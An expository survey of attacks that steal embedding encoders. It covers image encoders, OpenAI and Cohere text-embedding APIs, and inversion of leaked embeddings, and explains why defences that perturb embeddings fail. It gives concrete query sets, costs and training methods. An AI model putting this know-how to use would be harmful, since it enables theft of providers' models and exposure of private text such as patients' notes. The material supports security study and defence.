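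The bigger practical problem is the number of queries. Cont-Steal makes new altered versions on every pass through the data and sends them to the service, so a query set of 2,500 photographs requires 250,000 queries over 100 passes. Sha and colleagues put the total price of an attack at about $12, of which $10 pays for 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. But with 10,000 photographs and 100 passes, the procedure as published needs a million queries, which cost $1,000. Training the same small encoder from scratch cost the researchers about $59, so by that calculation stealing it would be much more expensive than training it.

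Wu and colleagues pointed out this drawback and designed an attack, RDA, to avoid it. Before training starts, RDA requests embeddings for ten altered versions of each photograph and stores their average, so training needs no further queries. The surrogate learns to match the average, using a loss that combines a contrastive term and a term that compares the vectors' lengths and angles. Wu and colleagues think the average is a better training signal than the original photograph's embedding alone, because the target's embeddings of altered versions can scatter widely when the photographs are unlike its training data.

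All the attacks targeted the same CIFAR10 encoder and used the same 2,500 photographs. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's. The average covers seven tasks, including the three shown. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Attack | Queries | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 2,500 | 96.2 | 63.4 | 45.4 | 64.0 |
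| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 98.8 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 73.9 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one version each | 2,500 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten versions each | 25,000 | 99.3 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 93.7 |

RDA with a single version of each photograph slightly beat Cont-Steal while using a hundredth as many queries. For a fixed number of queries, different photographs help more than different versions of the same one. With 2,500 queries, RDA scored 76.4% on CIFAR10 using 2,500 photographs and 65.4% using five versions each of 500 photographs.

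StolenEncoder did noticeably worse in Wu and colleagues' tests than in those of its inventors, Liu and colleagues. On traffic signs, its copy kept 64% of the target's accuracy, compared with the 98% Liu and colleagues reported for a similar target and the same number of queries. The classifiers used to evaluate the copies may partly explain the gap. Liu and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, which can rearrange a distorted embedding before classifying it, while Wu and colleagues used a linear probe, which can't. Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker a smaller surrogate. A published figure such as "98% of the target's accuracy" applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, including the classifier.

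### Clarifai and CLIP

Most of these targets were small encoders that the researchers had trained themselves. Liu and colleagues also attacked a paid service, Clarifai's General Embedding encoder, without knowing its architecture or training data. They queried it with 5,000 photographs from STL10, which cost $16 at $3.20 per thousand queries. Training the surrogate took about six minutes on one graphics processor. They notified Clarifai of the weakness.

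The researchers also copied CLIP's image encoder, using it as a stand-in for a large private encoder. They acknowledged that nobody needs to steal CLIP's, since OpenAI had already released it for anyone to download. Training the copy took all 113,000 photographs in STL10 and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 255,744 processor-hours for the original. At Clarifai's price, the queries would have cost about $362.

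The accuracies of classifiers built on the originals and the copies, in percent, were:

| Task | CLIP | CLIP copy | Clarifai | Clarifai copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 80.5 | 74.5 | 61.0 | 58.2 |

The copies scored within about six points of the originals on every task. The researchers paid $931.60 to run these tasks through the service because the four collections hold about 291,000 images, so the saving depends only on the number of embeddings needed. A customer who needs fewer than 5,000 would lose money by stealing the encoder, while one who needs millions would save far more than the researchers did.

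These results don't show whether the copy captured what Clarifai's customers pay for. Customers don't buy a general-purpose photograph encoder to read handwritten digits, and a good encoder has little advantage on these tasks. On traffic signs, Clarifai's encoder scored 61.0%, while the encoder that the same researchers trained locally on 2,500 photographs, without copying another encoder, scored 71.4%. The two experiments used different image sizes, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a test on which a commercial encoder does no better than a locally trained one can't show that an attacker has obtained something valuable.

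The Clarifai and CLIP results also lack a local baseline. In the CLIP case study, an attacker who holds 113,000 photographs could run SimCLR on them for free, and the study doesn't show how much worse the resulting encoder would have been.

The attacks differ more on harder tasks. In small-scale tests, Wu and colleagues had copies distinguish 200 bird species and 101 kinds of food. Copies made with StolenEncoder kept 45% of the target's accuracy on birds and 40% on food, compared with 55% and 79% for Cont-Steal and 57% and 80% for RDA. Copies that nearly match the target on digits and clothing can lose nearly half of the target's accuracy when the categories differ in fine detail.

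Wu and colleagues avoided commercial services because of the legal risk and simulated the attack on public models from Hugging Face and OpenMMLab. They assumed that the attacker knew only the length of the embeddings. The copies reached between 85% and 108% of the targets' accuracy on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Most of the evidence on commercial image encoders therefore comes from one service, tested on four easy tasks in 2022.

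### Copies that beat their targets

Several copies scored higher than the encoders they came from. When Liu and colleagues tested on house numbers, classifiers built on their CIFAR10 target got 59.6% right, and classifiers built on the copy got 77.0%, or 129% of the target's accuracy. They suspect that house numbers resemble the ImageNet photographs in the query set more than they resemble the target's training images.

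Scoring 129% of the target's accuracy is evidence against a faithful copy. If the copy classifies 77.0% of the images correctly and the target 59.6%, the copy must be right and the target wrong on at least 17.4% of the images. Something other than the target must account for these correct answers, possibly the copy's architecture. When Liu and colleagues attacked a target with a weak architecture, VGG19, the target scored 26.9% on traffic signs and the copy, which had a stronger architecture, scored 41.7%. This helps an attacker who wants a useful encoder, but the ratio of accuracies then reflects the attacker's own contribution as well as what the attacker stole.

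Agreement is better evidence of fidelity, especially when it exceeds the target's own accuracy. Sha and colleagues copied a public encoder whose classifier got 89.6% of CIFAR10 images right, and the copy agreed with it on 96.7%. Even if the two agreed on every image the target got right, they must have made the same mistake on at least another 7.1% of the images, more than two thirds of the target's mistakes. Independently trained encoders also share some mistakes, because certain photographs are hard for any model, but an overlap this large suggests that the copy learned a good deal of the target's particular behavior. The result covers only one task with ten categories and doesn't establish that the vectors themselves match.

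An attacker can also use a copy to construct adversarial examples against the original encoder. When Sha and colleagues did this with a Cont-Steal copy, the strongest method reduced the target's accuracy to 19.2%, compared with 23.5% for examples built on an unrelated model trained on house numbers. Across three methods, using the stolen copy lowered the target's accuracy by four to six percentage points more than using the unrelated model, so an attacker who only wants to fool the target gains little from stealing a copy.

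### Transformers and encoders that match images with text

The encoders described so far were mostly convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer encoders are *transformers*, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* (2022) extends encoder theft to transformers for both text and images. For images, it reduces the number of queries with semi-supervised learning, in which the surrogate also learns from photographs that the attacker never sends to the service.

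Sha and colleagues tested Cont-Steal on three public encoders: a standard vision transformer, CLIP's image encoder, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. They used STL10 photographs as queries and measured agreement on CIFAR10. Cont-Steal scored 0.942 on the vision transformer, 0.905 on CLIP and 0.624 on MAE, while plain matching scored between 0.451 and 0.553 on all three.

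So a transformer architecture does not by itself protect an encoder. MAE's greater resistance may come from its training. Learning to fill in patches gives an encoder no direct reason to return similar embeddings for two altered versions of a photograph, but Cont-Steal and StolenEncoder both assume this similarity when they train the surrogate. If that explains MAE's resistance, an attacker could avoid the problem by sending the same version of each photograph to the service and the surrogate.

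None of these tests checks whether a copy of CLIP's image encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder. CLIP is valued mainly because it embeds images and texts in the same space. This allows *zero-shot* classification, in which a customer classifies a photograph without any labeled examples by embedding a short description of each category and picking the one most similar to the photograph's embedding. The method works only if the image vector is correctly positioned relative to the text vectors. A rotated copy of CLIP's image encoder would fail at this completely, even if it did well in tests that train a new classifier.

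StolenEncoder trains the surrogate to return the target's own vectors, so its copy of CLIP might well work with CLIP's public text encoder. Liu and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labeled images, and Sha and colleagues also measured agreement between trained classifiers. Zero-shot classification with the text encoder would be a harder test because it has no training step to correct the copy's distortions.

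Wu and colleagues noticed that CLIP's image embeddings are spread less evenly than those of an encoder trained on images alone, which they attribute to text embeddings occupying part of the same space. Contrastive attacks push the surrogate's embeddings apart, which spreads them too evenly and makes them align less closely with CLIP's. When Wu and colleagues copied CLIP with 60,000 photographs, they therefore gave the alignment part of their loss 20 times the weight of the contrastive part. The attacker can tell from the returned embeddings that this adjustment is needed.

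The closest work on zero-shot use is *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which attacks encoders for graphs, or networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. These encoders produce embeddings that share a space with text. The attacker trains a surrogate on the returned embeddings with MSE, and the evaluation includes zero-shot performance on graphs outside the surrogate's training data. Repeating that evaluation on a copy of CLIP would be straightforward, since CLIP's text encoder is public.

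Researchers have been slow to study attacks on the kinds of vision models that companies now sell. According to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), attacks on image classifiers had targeted only convolutional models, and the theft of SimCLR and CLIP was a separate, emerging line of work. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, still lists complex state-of-the-art targets as an open problem. Within the work on encoders, *BESA* (2025) addresses services that perturb their embeddings.

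*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes an attack on current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attack infers how a model resizes an image and cuts it into patches, then uses that knowledge to build images that mislead the model. It does not extract the encoder's weights or embeddings.

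## Copying commercial text-embedding models

An attacker copying a text encoder can start from a public language model instead of random weights. The usual choice is BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. BERT already distinguishes many meanings, so the attacker mainly has to train it to represent them in the target's coordinates.

Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, copied sentence encoders using as few as one query for every 40 examples in the target's training set. The conditions favored the attacker. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, point out that the attacker knew each target's architecture and training data, and that the benchmark, SentEval, is simple and predates BERT. SentEval also doesn't test search, the main commercial use of text embeddings.

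Tamber and colleagues attacked two models then on sale, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, without knowing their architecture or training data. They tested the copies on search.

### The attack on OpenAI and Cohere

The query set came from MS MARCO, a public collection of questions that people typed into Bing and passages from web pages. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had about 8.4 million passages and 809,000 questions. They sent all of these to both services, trained on 8.7 million of the resulting text-embedding pairs, and used the other 500,000 to choose which version of the copy to keep.

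The attacker needs both questions and passages because an encoder may treat them differently. Cohere's customers state in each request whether a text is a search query or a document. The researchers gave their copy the same information by adding "Query: " or "Document: " before each text.

They made copies from two sizes of BERT, with 110 million weights (BERT base) and 340 million (BERT large). BERT produces one vector per token, and averaging these gives a single vector *h(x)* for the text *x*, with 768 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. OpenAI's embeddings have 3,072 numbers and Cohere's have 1,024, so the researchers added a linear layer, a matrix *M* that training adjusts along with the rest of the copy:

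$$s(x) = \frac{M\,h(x)}{\lVert M\,h(x)\rVert}$$

Copying OpenAI's encoder with BERT base requires *M* to have 3,072 rows and 768 columns. The product *Mh(x)* is a weighted sum of these columns, so it can vary in at most 768 independent directions. The work on redundancy suggests that OpenAI's embeddings probably don't make full use of all 3,072 dimensions. If they did, this limit would ruin the copy.

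Training raises the average cosine similarity between the copy's embedding *s* of a text and the service's embedding *t*. Both have length 1, so

$$\lVert t - s\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,(t\cdot s)$$

and raising the cosine similarity is the same as lowering the squared distance. Liu and colleagues' objection to cosine distance, that it ignores the lengths of the vectors, doesn't apply to services that return only vectors of length 1.

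### What a copy costs

The researchers estimated that the embeddings cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training on one graphics processor, rented at $0.74 an hour, took 104 hours (about $77) for BERT base and 268 hours (about $198) for BERT large. A BERT large copy of OpenAI's encoder was therefore the most expensive, at $286, and a BERT base copy of Cohere's was the cheapest, at $145.

Both query bills correspond to about 680 million tokens, or roughly 74 per text. Prices have changed little since then. OpenAI still charges $0.13 per million tokens for text-embedding-3-large. A staff reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Inconsistent pricing for text-embedding-3-large between model card and pricing page* gives half that price for batch jobs, which return results later. According to CostBench's *All Cohere Embed Plans & Pricing*, Cohere's version 3 models cost $0.10 and Embed 4 costs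 $0.12. Google charges $0.20 for text sent to Gemini Embedding 2, or half that in batches. Voyage AI's *Pricing* lists $0.12 for the largest Voyage 4 model, after 200 million free tokens per account.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of 680 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 | $88 |
| The same, in batches | $0.065 | $44 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | $0.10 | $68 |
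| Cohere Embed 4 | $0.12 | $82 |
| Cohere Embed 5, cheaper tier | $0.08 | $54 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.20 | $136 |
| The same, in batches | $0.10 | $68 |
| Voyage 4, largest model | $0.12 | $58 |

These figures are approximate because each company tokenizes text differently. If the processor still rented at the old price, the BERT large copy of OpenAI's encoder would now cost about $242 with batch prices, and the same attack on Google's would cost $334 without batch prices. Computing costs more than queries for a BERT large copy at any of these prices, but for a BERT base copy of OpenAI's encoder, queries cost more ($88) than computing ($77).

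Rate limits wouldn't delay the attacker much either. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows a million tokens a minute, enough to send the whole query set in a little over 11 hours. The highest tier allows ten million a minute.

### How well the copies search

The researchers tested each copy on 17 datasets from BEIR, none of which the copy had trained on. They tried three arrangements: the copy encoded both queries and passages, only the queries, or only the passages, with the service encoding the rest. The average nDCG@10 scores were:

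| Target and copy | Service alone | Copy encodes both | Copy encodes queries | Copy encodes passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, BERT large | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| Cohere, BERT base | 52.8 | 45.9 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| OpenAI, BERT large | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| OpenAI, BERT base | 52.5 | 43.5 | 45.6 | 47.4 |

When a BERT large copy replaces the service completely, it keeps 89% of the service's score for either target. Free keyword matching also scores well on BEIR, so this percentage makes the copies look better than they are. *LEAF* (Vujanic and Rückstiess, 2025) reports scores for BM25, a keyword-matching method, on 13 of the 17 datasets. On those 13, BM25 averages 43.5, Cohere's service 55.4 and OpenAI's service 54.9, while the BERT large copy of each service averages 49.0. Each copy therefore keeps a little under half of its service's lead over keyword matching.

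The losses also vary by task. On FEVER, which requires finding evidence for or against a factual claim, the copy of Cohere's encoder scored 70.7 and the service scored 89.0. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the copy scored 67.3 and the service 70.7. The copy of OpenAI's encoder nearly matched the service at finding duplicate Quora questions (88.0 against 88.9) but scored almost 15 points lower on questions about finance.

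The copies did much better on TREC-DL, two sets of test questions about the MS MARCO passages. The BERT large copy of Cohere's encoder scored 71.8 there, slightly above the original's 71.1, and the copy of OpenAI's encoder scored 68.8, compared with the original's 71.7. An attacker whose documents resemble the query set can therefore expect a better copy than the BEIR averages suggest.

BERT reads at most 512 tokens, while OpenAI's model accepts 8,192, so a customer who embeds whole contracts or reports could not do so with a BERT copy. The MS MARCO passages used for training are also only a few lines long. Tamber and colleagues expected longer and more varied training texts to help, and suggested starting from a newer language model.

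### Better copies from more varied text

Vujanic and Rückstiess, who work at MongoDB, imitated an encoder for a legitimate purpose: they wanted a small model that could search an index built with a large one, as in the Voyage 4 series. They used *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A paying customer of an embedding service has everything their method needs. The loss is the distance between the student's and the teacher's embeddings of the same text.

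Their search model, leaf-ir, has 23 million weights, about a fifth as many as BERT base, and its teacher has 109 million. The training set held some 6.6 million texts, including web pages, news articles, dictionary-style entries for English words, and questions about shopping and medicine. Training took 100 hours on one graphics processor. The average scores on 14 BEIR datasets were:

| Encoder | nDCG@10 |
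|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 42.5 |
| Model of the student's size, trained without a teacher | 50.9 |
| Student alone | 53.9 |
| Student for queries, teacher for documents | 54.8 |
| Teacher | 56.1 |

The student kept 84% of its teacher's lead over BM25, compared with under half for the copies of the commercial encoders. More varied training text is a plausible reason, as is the larger share of questions, which made up 28% of the training set compared with about 8% in the attack on OpenAI and Cohere. In Vujanic and Rückstiess's short trial runs, training on questions helped more than training on documents. But the teacher, a public model of modest size, was also a much easier target. The commercial encoders may be far larger, and it is unknown whether better data alone would bring their copies to 84%.

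The second row, arctic-embed-xs, gives a comparison that Tamber and colleagues left out. This model had the same contrastive training as the teacher, on the same datasets, but scored three points below the student. Vujanic and Rückstiess conclude that a small model is easier to train to approximate a good arrangement of vectors than to learn one without a teacher. Copying the target therefore gives an attacker more than the same amount of training data would, at least when the copy is small. The advantage may shrink for larger copies. Tamber and colleagues chose BERT partly because an openly trained model the size of BERT base had already come close to both commercial services on a standard set of search tests.

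The student's embeddings also still worked after the researchers cut them short or stored each number in fewer bits. The student inherited both properties from its teacher without being trained for them. Providers advertise these properties because they reduce the cost of storing an index, and a copy of a commercial encoder would probably inherit them too.

### Searching a provider's index with a copy

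The copy of Cohere's encoder performed best when it replaced only part of the service. Search scored 51.9, less than a point below the full service, when Cohere's encoder embedded the documents and the BERT large copy embedded the queries. The work on image encoders did not include this direct test of whether a copy is interchangeable with the original.

Tamber and colleagues explain that errors compound when the copy encodes both sides. To see how, let *q* be the service's embedding of a query, and let *a* and *b* be its embeddings of two documents. The service ranks *a* above *b* if *q*·(*a* − *b*) is positive. Suppose the copy returns *q* + *e* instead of *q*. The difference between the two scores becomes

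$$(q+e)\cdot(a-b) = q\cdot(a-b) + e\cdot(a-b)$$

and the order changes only if the second term has the opposite sign and outweighs the first. Only the part of the error that points along *a* − *b* matters.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, that part is usually small. Vujanic and Rückstiess's best student had an average error of about 0.3 for vectors of length 1, or an angle of 17 degrees. If such an error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, and *a* − *b* has length 1, it typically shifts the difference between the scores by about 0.3/√768, or 0.01. When the copy also encodes the documents, *a* and *b* each have their own error, and the typical shift grows to about 0.02. Real errors aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They are consistent with what Vujanic and Rückstiess call a *robustness margin*, the amount of error a search system can have before its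 results get much worse.

This argument implies that copying the queries should do less harm than copying the documents, since it introduces one error instead of two. The results for Cohere agree, but those for OpenAI do not, with scores of 47.4 for copied queries and 49.7 for copied documents. The copy of OpenAI's encoder was evidently worse at queries. The small share of questions in the training set does not readily explain this, because the copy of Cohere's encoder learned from the same set and handled queries very well. Tamber and colleagues do not explain the difference.

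Saving on fees is a weak reason to search an existing index with a copy. The most expensive copy cost $286, which would buy about 220 million ten-token queries from OpenAI. Privacy and speed are better reasons. Vujanic and Rückstiess's student encoded queries 7.3 times as fast as its teacher on an ordinary server.

Tamber and colleagues also mention that an attacker who wants a page to rank highly in a search engine built on a commercial encoder could try thousands of wordings on a copy of the encoder and publish the one that scores best. They didn't test whether those rankings would carry over to the original.

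### Why Cohere's encoder was easier to copy

On TREC-DL, the BERT base copy of Cohere's encoder learned from far fewer examples than the copy of OpenAI's. The scores, with the copy encoding both sides, were:

| Target | 100,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs | 8.7 million pairs | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 67.5 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI | 59.4 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 |

The copy of Cohere's encoder made with 100,000 pairs beat the copy of OpenAI's made with four times as many. The Cohere copy would have cost about $5, with less than a dollar for the queries and the rest for six hours of computing. It was weaker on unfamiliar material, averaging 52.1 over six tests, four of them from BEIR, compared with 55.4 for the copy made with 8.7 million pairs and 59.1 for the service.

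Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder is a version of BERT. Cohere published the encoder's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, in a file that labels it as BERT's. The encoder's 512-token limit and 1,024-number embeddings also match BERT large. This matters because a copy has less to learn if it starts from the same language model as its target.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the researchers tried only BERT as a starting point. OpenAI's longer embeddings could also have made its encoder harder to copy. And the difference nearly vanishes in the test that matters most to someone who wants a complete replacement, where the BERT large copies scored 5.7 points below Cohere's service on BEIR and 5.8 below OpenAI's. A fair test would copy both encoders again, starting from a language model unrelated to BERT.

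### Plain matching beats a contrastive loss

Cont-Steal's contrastive loss worked better than plain matching on images but worse on text. Tamber and colleagues trained BERT base copies of Cohere's encoder on 100,000 pairs. Over the same six tests, training with the cosine loss gave an average score of 52.1, while the contrastive loss gave 47.1 with the temperature *τ* at 0.05 and 21.2 at 0.01. Sha and colleagues hadn't specified a temperature for Cont-Steal, so Tamber's group chose two values that are common in training search models. Since the higher temperature did much better, an even higher one might have closed more of the gap.

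Judging by the formula, a temperature of 0.01 probably failed so badly because the loss can nearly vanish while the copy's vector is still far from the target's. In a batch of 256 texts, the copy's embedding of one text has one match and 510 non-matches. Once the match leads every non-match by 0.1 in cosine similarity, each non-match carries a weight of at most *e*<sup>−10</sup> relative to the match. The loss is then nearly zero, so further training does little to bring the two vectors closer. The cosine loss keeps falling as they get closer, until they coincide.

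Another reason, Tamber and colleagues suggest, is that many texts in a batch may be similar, and a contrastive loss pushes similar texts apart. Vujanic and Rückstiess add that a distance loss corrects every number in the embedding, whereas a contrastive loss conveys only which texts should be closer than others. Their student model trained well with batches of just 32.

The attackers in the image experiments also started from random weights and often had only a few thousand photographs, sometimes of the wrong kind. Comparing the photographs with one another helped make up for that. An attacker who starts from BERT and has millions of varied texts has less need for such comparisons, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

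### One copy of two encoders

A single copy can learn from both services. Tamber and colleagues joined Cohere's 1,024 numbers for each text to OpenAI's 3,072 and trained a BERT large copy to return all 4,096. Each half has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two services' similarities:

$$\cos\big([u_1,u_2],[v_1,v_2]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_1\cdot v_1 + u_2\cdot v_2)$$

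Searching with the joined vectors uses the two services as an ensemble. This averaged 62.6 over the same six tests, compared with 59.1 for Cohere alone and 60.2 for OpenAI alone. The copy of both averaged 57.7, a point better than the copy of Cohere's encoder and 2.7 points better than the copy of OpenAI's. It still trailed each service on average and beat both on only one test.

The attacker can also discard the final linear layer and search with BERT's own shorter vectors. With these 768-number vectors, the BERT base copies of Cohere's and OpenAI's models averaged 55.3 and 53.8, compared with 55.4 and 53.3 with the full-length vectors. An index of the shorter vectors takes a quarter of the space of OpenAI's, but the shorter vectors can't be mixed with embeddings from the service.

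### Advice to providers

Tamber and colleagues advise providers to build their encoders on a language model that outsiders can't guess or obtain, and to avoid revealing details such as the tokenizer. However, the copy of OpenAI's encoder reached almost the same BEIR average as the copy of Cohere's, even though the researchers couldn't identify what OpenAI had built on. Hiding the starting point might still raise the number of queries an attacker needs.

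Attackers can also train a copy on embeddings that a company has published. Cohere had released its embeddings of the MS MARCO passages and the BEIR datasets for other researchers to use, which gave attackers millions of text-embedding pairs without any queries. The researchers told both companies about the attack more than a month before publishing, and kept the copies and the training code private.

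### Copies made from leaked embeddings

An attacker may not be able to query the encoder. Suppose someone breaks into a company's database and finds some documents stored with their embeddings, and many more embeddings without their documents. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, train a surrogate encoder on the document-embedding pairs and use it to recover the missing text.

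The surrogate is a frozen public encoder followed by a linear layer trained to convert its embeddings into the target's. One term in the loss is the squared difference between the converted and leaked embeddings. A second compares the surrogate's cosine similarity for each pair of texts in a batch with the target's, so that the surrogate also preserves relationships between texts.

Keeping the public encoder fixed reduces the amount of data needed. If the encoder returns 768 numbers, 768 independent pairs are enough to determine a linear map, as in the earlier linear example, and additional pairs help average out the errors from an imperfect fit. The researchers used 8,000 pairs in most experiments, about a thousandth of the number used to copy OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders.

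After building the surrogate, the attacker can use it to embed any amount of public text and train a language model to turn embeddings back into sentences. Huang and colleagues found that this attack achieved about 50% of the score of an attacker who could query the real encoder when it used 2,000 leaked pairs, and more than 70% with 8,000. This ratio, which they call the "stealing rate", is based on how similar the recovered sentences are to the originals, and a poor copy of the encoder can still do fairly well on it. In one experiment with 8,000 pairs, the similarity was 0.33 without a surrogate, 0.41 with a surrogate trained without the matching losses, and 0.49 with the full method. Half of the gain therefore came without any training to match the target.

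Recovered sentences can still reveal sensitive details. The researchers leaked 4,000 opening sentences from hospital notes to their attacker, which then reconstructed other opening sentences from embeddings produced by SBERT, a public sentence encoder. The reconstructions had the correct patient age in 99% of cases and the correct disease in 79%, compared with 8% and 19% without a surrogate. They had the correct sex in 99% of cases, only slightly above the 95% achieved without a surrogate.

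The choice of public encoder made little difference. Using the target's own encoder as the surrogate was slightly better for two of the three targets and worse for the third. This weakens the case that an attacker must guess which encoder the target started from, although a surrogate good enough for recovering text may be a poor replacement for the target in search.

Recovering text more accurately usually requires querying the encoder. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies an older method, Vec2Text, to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Vec2Text guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess. With up to five corrections, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from minor formatting differences. If the provider cut off the attacker's account, a sufficiently faithful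 copy of the encoder could embed the guesses instead, but nobody has shown that a copy made from a few thousand leaked pairs is faithful enough.

The attacker may also need to find out which encoder a company uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how to do this for a search system whose documents are public. The attacker runs the same queries through the system and through each candidate encoder, then eliminates every candidate that retrieves a different set of documents. Instructions such as "Short answer only" and strings of random letters can separate the candidates well, because encoders place such inputs in different parts of their spaces. The attacker doesn't need to see any embeddings, but the method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates.

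## Why noise, rounding and truncation do not protect embeddings

The attacks described so far assume that the service returns each embedding exactly as the encoder computes it. A provider could alter the numbers before returning them, hoping that customers' classifiers and searches will still work but a copy trained on the altered numbers will not.

Researchers have tested four ways to alter the embedding vectors a provider returns. *Random noise* adds a random number to each entry of the vector, usually drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation *σ* sets the strength. *Rounding* keeps only a few decimals of each entry. *Top-k truncation* keeps the *k* entries with the largest absolute values and replaces the rest with zero. An *optimized perturbation* is the small change, calculated for each query, that would most damage a copy in training.

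These methods come from work on protecting classifiers. A classifier service can distort its probabilities without changing the top category, so a customer who only wants the category loses nothing. But an embedding provider doesn't know which features of the vector a given customer relies on, so any distortion might damage something that customer needs.

### Noise averages out for the attacker

Suppose the service returns *f<sub>t</sub>(x)* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise with an average of zero. An attacker who trains a surrogate *f<sub>s</sub>* with squared error has this expected loss on input *x*:

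$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_t(x)+\varepsilon-f_s(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert f_t(x)-f_s(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon\rVert^2$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2𝔼[*ε*]·(*f<sub>t</sub>(x)* − *f<sub>s</sub>(x)*), which is zero because the noise has mean zero. The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so training can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the surrogate returns the clean embedding, *f<sub>t</sub>(x)*, as it would be without noise.

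That holds for the average over unlimited data, but with a limited query set, some noise gets into the copy. In the earlier example of a linear service with *n* inputs, an attacker who fits the matrix by least squares to *q* noisy answers gets a typical error of *σ*√(*n*/*q*) in each output number. With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 queries, that is a tenth of the noise in the vectors the service returns. Noise therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs, since halving the error takes four times as many.

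An honest customer can't average in the same way. A classifier with weights *w* gives a noisy embedding the score

$$w\cdot(z+\varepsilon) = w\cdot z + w\cdot\varepsilon$$

The customer may learn good weights from many noisy examples, but the service adds new noise to the embedding of each new photograph, which changes the photograph's score by *w*·*ε*. The customer could cut the noise to a tenth by requesting the same photograph's embedding 100 times and averaging the results, but this would cost 100 times as much. The attacker's finished surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine and adds no noise.

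If a provider returns the same noise whenever it receives the same input, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request. Carlini and colleagues assumed this when they simulated adding noise to language models' scores, and they still expected more noise to make extraction harder and the outputs less useful. A surrogate can still average across inputs, because two similar photographs get unrelated noise. A network that fits both with one set of weights tends to learn what their embeddings have in common.

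Text services usually return vectors of length 1, so a provider might add noise and then rescale. This doesn't prevent extraction either if the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The noisy vectors scatter evenly around the original, so their average points in the same direction as the original, and training with cosine similarity recovers that direction.

The argument that a surrogate averages out the noise has two gaps. A surrogate with millions of weights and only a few thousand queries may memorize the noise instead. Also, the errors from rounding, truncation and optimized perturbations don't have to average to zero, so their effect on a copy has to be measured experimentally.

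### Rounding and truncation

Liu and colleagues ran those experiments with three SimCLR encoders, trained on STL10, on CIFAR10 and on Food101, a collection of food photographs. Each encoder returned 512 numbers. The task was again to recognize traffic signs. The customer's classifier used altered embeddings both in training and in testing. The attacker trained a StolenEncoder copy on altered embeddings, then built a classifier on the copy's own output. Each cell gives the customer's accuracy followed by the copy's, in percent:

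| Embeddings returned | STL10 target | Food101 target | CIFAR10 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.97 / 74.57 | 79.69 / 78.12 | 80.67 / 79.43 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 74.62 / 75.69 | 79.28 / 78.08 | 80.50 / 79.08 |
| Rounded to one decimal | 66.25 / 75.10 | 70.13 / 78.73 | 72.87 / 77.05 |
| 50 largest entries | 67.93 / 72.68 | 69.35 / 77.14 | 72.57 / 74.48 |
| 10 largest entries | 48.67 / 63.44 | 47.40 / 61.30 | 56.59 / 61.39 |
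| 5 largest entries | 41.06 / 47.76 | 36.36 / 28.16 | 47.77 / 51.59 |

Rounding embeddings to one decimal place lowered customers' results by 8 to 10 points. Two of the three stolen copies did slightly better than without rounding, and the third lost 2.4 points. The stolen copies outperformed the rounded service.

Rounding errors behave much like noise when they differ from one input to the next. If an embedding entry should be 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 for four similar photographs, the service might round these to 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which still average 0.15. A surrogate that can't easily reproduce the jump from 0.1 to 0.2 will fit a smoother curve, which is closer to the original values than the rounded values it was trained on.

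Copies also beat the service in nearly every case when it truncated its embeddings, by almost 15 points when it kept ten entries of the STL10 encoder. This is more surprising because truncation always pulls entries toward zero, so its errors don't average out. The likely reason is that an entry that narrowly makes the top ten for one photograph narrowly misses it for a similar one. A copy trained on both returns a value in between, which reflects how strong the entry tends to be for such photographs, while a customer receives either the full value or zero. Truncation did hurt the copy more than the customers when the service kept five entries of the Food101 encoder, but those customers lost more than half of their accuracy.

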